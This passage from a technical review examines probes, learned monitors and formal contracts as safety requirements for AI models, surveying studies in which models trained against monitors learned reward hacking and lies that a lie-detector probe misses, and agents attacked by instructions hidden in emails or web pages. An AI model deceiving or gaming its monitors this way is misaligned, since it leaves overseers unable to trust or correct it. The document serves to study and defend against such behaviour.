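On the medical questions, both improved designs brought the rate down to that of models trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. On the biographies, the judge almost eliminated the problem, but the probe had little effect. The probe had detected 68% of the violations in its training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hack. Screening and easier problems made the probe's result slightly worse on the biographies, so these improvements do not help on every task.

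These loopholes were known in advance, so the monitors' error rate could be measured. Developers seldom know the loopholes beforehand, and Wong and colleagues warn that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the task itself.

### Lie detectors can produce honest models

Using a probe in training does not always end badly. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case where people prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them to the lie. They built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, a company's finance chief asks an AI system about rumours of a problem, and the system either reports an incident from its log or denies it.

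A linear probe trained on 5% of the examples then helped label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie the probe detected scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. The best strategy was therefore still to lie without being detected.

If the probe caught a share p of all lies at random, a lie would earn 2(1 − p) − p points on average. This is more than the truth earns only if p is below one third. In the experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning lied in over 85% of their answers when the probe's catch rate was below about 70%. The gap between one third and 70% suggests that the models learned to tell lies that the probe misses.

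Three conditions favoured honesty:

- *A high catch rate.* With a probe that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the model's answers were deceptive. With one that caught 57%, 93% were.
- *Little exploration.* Reinforcement learning lets a model try many answers and find those that earn the most. Direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, kept deception below 25% at realistic catch rates.
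- *A strong pull towards an honest model.* Cundy and Gleave subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the model's answers became less like those of a reference model. At a catch rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies.

The first condition was easy to meet here because the probe caught 91% of lies with a false-alarm rate of only 1%. It had been trained on the same kind of lie it was checking for. Probes do much worse on unfamiliar lies, so a developer who measures the catch rate on familiar ones could easily overestimate how safe it is to train with the probe.

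### Features as rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. In this method, developed at the company Goodfire, probes first find suspicious claims in Gemma-3-12B's answers. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each claim, and further probes score the result. These probes had learned to predict the verdicts of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Using probes for the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini instead.

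The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of that did not come from training the model to be more accurate:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text influenced what the model wrote next | 35 |
| Corrections resolved the claims they addressed | 13 |

The total also depends on writing 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to choose among them.

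The most important protection against gaming was that the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model. This copy processed the text written by the model in training, so training could affect the reward only through that text. The reward also depended on whether the text was readable and on topic. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it had not simply become more cautious.

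With a frozen copy, the model can still earn undeserved reward from text that the probe misjudges. Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so any mistakes it made consistently would not have shown up in the results. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of gaming in their 360 training steps, but say this could change with more optimization.

### Keeping a concept from growing during fine-tuning

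Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, a side effect called *emergent misalignment*. One method for preventing this, concept ablation fine-tuning (2025), removes chosen concept directions from the model's activations during training.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, instead penalize the growth of particular features. They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after the harmful fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder to find features that had changed. They kept 20 that passed a causal test in both directions: strengthening the change made the original model misbehave, and reversing it made the misaligned model behave better. They then started again from the original model and added a penalty to the training loss. For a feature that grows with misalignment, the penalty is

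λ · max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's value in the model being trained, z₀ is its value in a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets the strength. If z₀ is 0.2 and z rises to 0.5, the penalty is 0.09λ. If z falls to 0.1, there is no penalty, so training can still change the feature in the harmless direction.

Across six kinds of bad advice or faulty code, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model still learned the narrow task almost as well. Penalizing randomly chosen features did not work, which supports testing whether a feature causally affects the model's behavior before building a requirement on it into training.

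When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, however, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They considered whether the features had changed their meaning, but the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well. Freezing all the later layers did not stop the misalignment from returning. A new search found other features at the same layer that could produce the same behaviour, and penalizing these as well kept misalignment lower. The original penalty had blocked only 20 of tens of thousands of features, and the training objective still rewarded using the others.

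Another approach removes that reason. A *persona vector* is a direction for a character trait, such as a tendency to be evil. To build one, researchers average a model's activations when prompts tell it to be evil and subtract the average when prompts tell it to be helpful, as *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes. In *preventative steering*, they add this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards.

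Adding an unwanted trait during training can keep the model from learning it. Suppose the training data would push the activation from 0.2 to 1.0 along the trait's vector. If the researchers add 0.8 during training, the data no longer push the weights in that direction. When they remove the vector after training, the activation returns to about 0.2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same explanation: the model can fit the data without shifting along the vector.

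Preventative steering does not base any reward on the vector's reading, so it creates much less incentive for the model to produce a false one. The vector may still be a poor match for the trait, or it may affect other behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) therefore measures attack success, compliance with unsafe requests and general knowledge at 13 steering strengths. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison, preventative steering prevented less misalignment than BLOCK-EM when both had the same effect on the narrow task.

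### When fine-tuning leaves a probe out of date

A probe can stop working even if nobody trains against it. The "wheels" probe with weights (2, −1) and constant −1 gives a photograph with activation (1.5, 0.5) a score of 1.5. Suppose fine-tuning changes the encoder so that the same photograph produces (0.9, 0.9). The score falls to −0.1, and the probe no longer detects wheels. If the head has changed along with the encoder, the network may still label the photograph a truck, so its output would not show that the probe is out of date.

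How quickly this happens varies. Prasad and colleagues' reward probes selected corrections equally well using the trained model's activations or the original's. In experiments by Ying and colleagues, however, chatbot training made truth probes worse at detecting sycophantic lies. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that even prompting a model with different personas changed its direction for the same trait, such as assertiveness.

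Developers can test for this by running a fixed set of labelled examples through the model after each update. If the probe has become less accurate, they can fit a new one to the new activations, but this changes the requirement's concept map, so they have to prove the requirement again. A proof also applies only to the weights the verifier analysed, so any change to the head requires a new proof even if the probe still works. A monitored envelope like the one for the Audi network needs rebuilding too, because ordinary images may now produce activations outside it.

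### A learned score as a hard constraint

Steering doesn't change the model's weights and can come with a proof, so it might seem to avoid these problems. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026) tested steering of this kind on image generators in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, using control barrier functions as BarrierSteer does.

The generators start from random noise and turn it into an image in many small steps. Noise almost never satisfies the constraint, so the method begins with a relaxed version and tightens it at every step. Suppose one pixel must match a reference colour to within a squared distance of 0.005, and the noise starts at a squared distance of 3. Halfway through, the limit is about 1.5, and at the end it is 0.005. At each step, the method makes the smallest correction that keeps the image within the current limit.

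This worked every time for constraints that the researchers could write down directly. For example, they could place a particular window in a picture of a bedroom. In a robot task, they limited how sharply the planned movements could change, and violations fell from an average of 14 per episode to zero.

They also tried to exclude inappropriate content, which nobody has a formula for. As the barrier function, they used confidence scores based on CLIP and the outputs of neural classifiers. These attempts failed on several occasions in preliminary experiments. The classifiers sometimes gave unsafe images high safety scores, so the constraint already held and the method made no correction. The theorem was still true, because it only guaranteed that the score would be good.

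A second failure involved an ordinary pixel constraint. Stable Diffusion v1.5 generates a compressed *latent* of 16,384 numbers, which a decoder turns into an image of 786,432 numbers. Gadginmath and colleagues applied the corrections to the latent and measured the constraint on the decoded image. The reference window came out blurred and in the wrong colours, and it partly blended into the wall.

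They attribute this to the decoder, which is not invertible and distorts the boundary of the constraint. That explanation seems incomplete because, as they acknowledge, if a latent satisfies a constraint measured on its decoded image, the image satisfies it by definition. There are two more direct explanations. The method uses a linear approximation at each step, which may be poor when the correction has to pass through a complicated decoder. There may also be no latent that decodes to an exact copy of the window, since each number in the latent has to account for 48 in the image.

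The first failure is more serious for requirements on language models. A better decoder or smaller steps might fix the blurred window, but neither would correct a score that is wrong about which outputs are safe.

### Should probes enter training at all?

Some people in AI safety call the use of interpretability tools in training "the most forbidden technique". They think a probe is most valuable as an independent check, and they worry that training could make its readings look good without making the model safe. Developers would then lose the check, perhaps without noticing, and be worse off than with a model that misbehaved openly.

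Nanda (2026) defends this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and one of the three researchers behind the study of reward hacking, does not know whether using model internals in training would do more good than harm in the most advanced models. But he thinks it could plausibly be very helpful, and he considers it a clear mistake not to find out. He also expects it to be awkward to add to the training systems that leading companies use.

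*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* shares Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism of the straightforward version of this training for language models, but supports looking for better versions. Its main example is the human brain. People can feel rewarded by the belief that a distant friend is happy, so part of the brain's reward seems to depend on what the brain has learned to represent. This shows that such a system can exist, though developers may not know how to build one.

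Another argument for using probes is that penalizing clumsy deception early might prevent skilled deception from developing, if a model can only become a skilled deceiver by first being a clumsy one. But training against a probe that misses some clumsy lies would reward the lies it misses, so this argument works only if the probe catches nearly all of them from the start.

The experiments do not justify banning training with probes altogether or trusting it in general. The case for it seems strongest for problems like hallucination, where someone can later check the facts. It is weakest for deception that people cannot recognise, because a good outcome depends on how often the probe catches the deception, and nobody can measure that.

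Developers can keep some probes out of training and use them only to check the result. Cundy and Gleave recommend this *held-out* monitoring. If the training probe shows an improvement and a held-out probe does not, the training probe may no longer measure what it did before.

Held-out monitors can share the weaknesses of the ones used in training. After Wong and colleagues trained models against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. Two probes trained on the same examples at the same layer would probably share even more errors, so a held-out probe should use different examples and, if possible, a different layer or method.

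Developers also have to limit how often they use the held-out probe's results to adjust training. If they keep adjusting until the model passes, they are partly selecting for models that pass because of that probe's errors, and they need another probe for the final check.

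## When is it better to write the requirement over sensors, outputs or actions?

Most of the trouble with probes arises because the requirement refers to a learned concept. If engineers can write the requirement over physical measurements, the text a model writes or the actions it takes, they don't have to show that a probe detects the right concept, and the requirement doesn't depend on probe readings that training could spoil.

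| Rule over | Example | What people can prove | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Do not drive forward when an obstacle is within 20 cm | A small final network obeys the rule for most sensor readings | The sensors |
| Outputs | The reply contains no address from this list | Limits on the probability of a violation, for one prompt | The program that checks the text |
| Actions | No refund before approval | A monitor blocks every call that breaks the rule | The record of calls |
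| Concepts | No deceptive answers | The later layers obey the rule for a set of activations | The probe |

### Sensors

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a robot's controller into two networks. A large pretrained network takes the camera image and an instruction, such as "go to the red circle", and compresses them into a short list of numbers called the context. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons then chooses the action from the context and readings from safety sensors.

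The rules refer only to the sensors. An indoor robot, for example, measures distances along 11 laser beams spread over the 180° in front of it. If the three middle beams all measure 0.2 metres or less, it must not drive forward. In general, a rule has the form

for every s in R and every c in C, S(s, c) is not an unsafe action,

where S is the small network, s the sensor readings, R the readings to which the rule applies, c the context, and C the set of all contexts whose numbers lie between −1 and 1. The design forces the context into that range, and the verifier assumes nothing else about it. A proof therefore holds even if the large network misreads the image or the instruction. Cheng and colleagues' proof for the Audi network, by contrast, did not cover right bends that the probe missed. The drawback is that the small network must also behave safely for contexts that the large network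 would never produce.

The trained networks did not obey the rules for every input. The verifier certifies regions of the input space, with 99.99% confidence that the networks break a rule on at most 0.5% of the certified volume. Outside the certified regions, a *shield* checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. With the shield, none of the simulated robots broke a rule.

| Simulated task | Certified share of inputs | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
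|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. The off-the-shelf model lost 12 points, though Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small. It lost this much despite having a larger certified share than the custom model. The certified share counts all inputs equally, while a robot meets some much more often than others.

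They also tested the shield on a physical robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 27.8% of runs without it. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way. Eighteen runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

These results depend on the sensors. The robot's laser scans a single plane, so it cannot detect a table top above that plane. If a beam returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres, so a surface that reflects nothing back would look like open space. A thin table leg might shorten only one of the three beams, and then the rule would not apply.

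Some requirements concern things that no sensor measures. Corsi and colleagues give the example of not placing a glass cup near the edge of a table. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that a system's perception component should output an explicit description of the objects around the system, along with its uncertainty, and report "unknown" when the conditions for a reliable reading do not hold. Engineers could then write the rule about the cup over that description. But a learned model would still produce the description, so they would have to test whether the model recognises glass cups, as they would test a probe.

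### Outputs

For a language model, engineers can write the requirement over the finished text. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt meets a requirement. The method needs a deterministic program that passes or fails each complete response.

Each run of the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. BEAVER extends the most probable unfinished response first and keeps two totals, the probability of all responses that have passed so far and of all that have failed. At any point,

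total passed ≤ probability that the response passes ≤ 1 − total failed.

In Wadhwa and colleagues' toy example, a user asks for a list of files and the checker forbids certain commands, including "rm", which deletes files. The model's first word is "ls" with probability 0.60 and "rm" with probability 0.12. After "ls", it continues with "-la" with probability 0.60, so "ls -la" has a probability of 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. After eight runs of the model, responses with a total probability of 0.58 have passed and one with a probability of 0.09 has failed. The probability of passing is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91, with the remaining 0.33 in responses that BEAVER has not yet resolved.

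One experiment tested whether models reveal email addresses. Each prompt gave five people's names and email addresses, a sixth person's name, and instructions meant to overcome any reluctance to answer. A response failed if it contained any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. BEAVER showed with certainty that the probability of a leak was above 10% on 145 to 162 of the 300 prompts, depending on the model. It needed 15 to 26 runs per prompt on average. Checking randomly sampled responses gave nearly the same verdicts but took about 13 times as many runs.

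The computation needed rises steeply with the length of the response. Responses in the email test had at most 16 tokens. For code completions of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER needed about 1,140 runs and two minutes per prompt, and still left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided. Proving that a model is safe can be harder than proving that it is not, because a refusal can take many forms, each with a low probability. In one test, 301 of the chains of reasoning sampled from a reasoning model contained a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify only one of the answers that followed as safe.

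The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which companies often do not provide. Each result covers one prompt, but Wadhwa and colleagues extend the method by drawing prompts at random. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their email collection are risky for every model they tested. That figure applies only to this collection, which they designed to provoke leaks.

A requirement written over outputs can still depend on a learned term if its checker uses one. Wadhwa and colleagues tested for toxic language with a neural classifier, so their results are relative to that classifier, just as a concept requirement is relative to its concept map.

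### Actions

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which call software tools to send emails, issue refunds or change files. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write rules over these calls. A *contract* consists of an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. One guarantee for a shop's agent is

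(no refund until a policy check) or (no refund at all).

A second condition can limit the refund amount. If the limit is $42 and the agent proposes a refund of $50, the monitor blocks the call before it takes effect and returns the broken rule to the agent. The monitor uses only the names, order and contents of the calls, so it needs no probe and always gives the same verdict for the same sequence of calls. Because it keeps a history, it can also detect a refund proposed before a required policy check.

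Xiao and colleagues tested the contracts on customer-service tasks in seven fields. The contracts raised the share of forbidden tasks that were stopped from 32% to 98%, while the agent's success on permitted tasks barely changed, from 91% to 90%. Putting the rules in the agent's prompt instead stopped 94% of forbidden tasks, but success on permitted tasks was only 64%. With a weaker model, the prompted rules stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still stopped 98%.

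However, blocking unsafe calls does not always make an agent finish its task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, and the survey gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest certainty rating.

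Contracts also cannot detect harm that involves no call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that hid instructions in the emails or web pages an agent read. The contracts reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious call, for instance because the harm was in the agent's written answer. In the rest, the agent made a call with legitimate values. A payment to a familiar account looks the same whether the agent is serving its user or an attacker, so a contract cannot tell which.

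Someone also has to translate the rule into a formula. On one benchmark in Dantas and colleagues' survey, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, people checked the contracts before use. The same check seems necessary for concept requirements.

### One requirement in three versions

Suppose that a hospital's assistant reads patient records, answers questions and sends emails, and that it must not disclose a patient's identity. No physical sensor measures disclosure, but engineers could write the requirement in the other three ways:

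- *Concept version.* While the assistant writes to anyone outside the care team, a probe for "revealing who the patient is" stays below its threshold.
- *Output version.* The probability that a reply contains a name, birth date or record number from the hospital's list is below 0.1%.
- *Action version.* Once the assistant has opened a record, it sends emails only to the care team. As a contract, this is: always (open record implies always (send email implies recipients ⊆ care team)).

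The table compares them on four invented leaks. The entries follow from the definitions, not from an experiment.

| Leak to an outsider | Concept | Output | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply gives the patient's full name | Probably covered | Covered | Missed |
| A reply mentions "the only heart-transplant patient in the village" | Covered if the probe recognises such descriptions | Missed | Missed |
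| The assistant emails the record as an attachment | Uncertain | Missed | Covered |
| The assistant uploads the record to a public website | Uncertain | Missed | Missed unless the rule includes uploads |

The concept version is the only one that might cover the village patient, because nobody can list every description that identifies someone. But its results are the least certain. The probe will miss some share γ of disclosures, and an activation it accepts can still lead to text that reveals the patient. In the attachment example, the assistant may write only a file number, which a probe trained on sentences about people might not respond to.

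The assistant has to represent who the patient is to do its work, so the probe must also distinguish revealing the patient's identity from reading a record. The probe's training data would need examples of both.

The output version fails when the assistant misspells a name or spreads the clues over several replies, each of which passes the checker. The action version can be too strict as well as too loose. It would block an email ordering bandages from a supplier if the assistant had opened a record earlier.

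The hospital would do best to use all three. The contract suits emails because every email requires a call, and checking for names with the list takes little compute. The probe is then needed only for the remaining leaks. If the list misses 20 of 100 leaks in replies and the probe catches half of those, 10 get through. But if engineers had trained the probe on examples labelled with the same list, it would probably miss most of the 20.

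### What concept requirements add to a safety argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use. Carmakers build such arguments under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, drew up a template for the part that concerns a neural network. To argue that systematic faults are unlikely, engineers have to support three claims:

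1. The network performs safely on a representative set of tests.
2. It uses the correct concepts and relations.
3. Small changes to the input do not upset it.

Concept requirements belong under the second claim, which Schwalbe and Schels divide further into two parts. The network must use the essential concepts, and it must reason sensibly with them. For example, a classifier of speed-limit signs must distinguish digits. Named concepts provide the terms for formal rules about the network's reasoning, such as the rule that a head usually belongs to a pedestrian. Schwalbe and Schels include this claim because road scenes are too varied to rely on tests alone.

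In a small experiment, they trained probes on a traffic-sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy to locate digits. For the digit 3, the best method's average overlap with the correct area was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. The safety case also includes the claim that the network *uses* the concept, and checking that requires the erasure or replacement tests described earlier.

Sensor and action rules support the claim that the system will not do a particular thing. Where such a rule covers the whole hazard, a concept requirement adds little. A concept requirement is more useful when the safety case includes a claim about the model itself that nobody can settle by watching its behaviour, such as the claim that it has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu do accept behavioural tests to show that a model has a capability or to measure its bias.

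For claims about the model, Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a developer submits three kinds of internal evidence and an independent body reproduces it. If the claim is that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, a probe must recognise the relevant requests with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.95. Disabling certain components must reduce refusals, and a comparison must show that the mechanism appeared during safety training. Developers could train a model to pass any one of these tests, but Seth and Sankarapu hope it would be harder for a model to pass all three without having the claimed property.

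A threshold of 0.95 is demanding, and the Apollo deception probe fell well short of it on lies that models had learned in training. The trial is also limited to claims that the independent body can check on examples it has withheld. It could test a claim about refusal, but not "this model has no hidden objective", which is the kind of claim for which Seth and Sankarapu say internal evidence is most needed. They think probes and small interventions are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of tests is not yet feasible on the largest models.

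According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This trend is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

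This approach is workable for the hospital's assistant because the contract and the list of names would still stop many leaks if the probe failed. Deception has no equivalent of these checks, since a deceptive answer may involve no forbidden call or word. A developer who cannot rely on a probe to detect deception can still limit what the model can do, for example by restricting its tools or requiring a person to approve serious actions.
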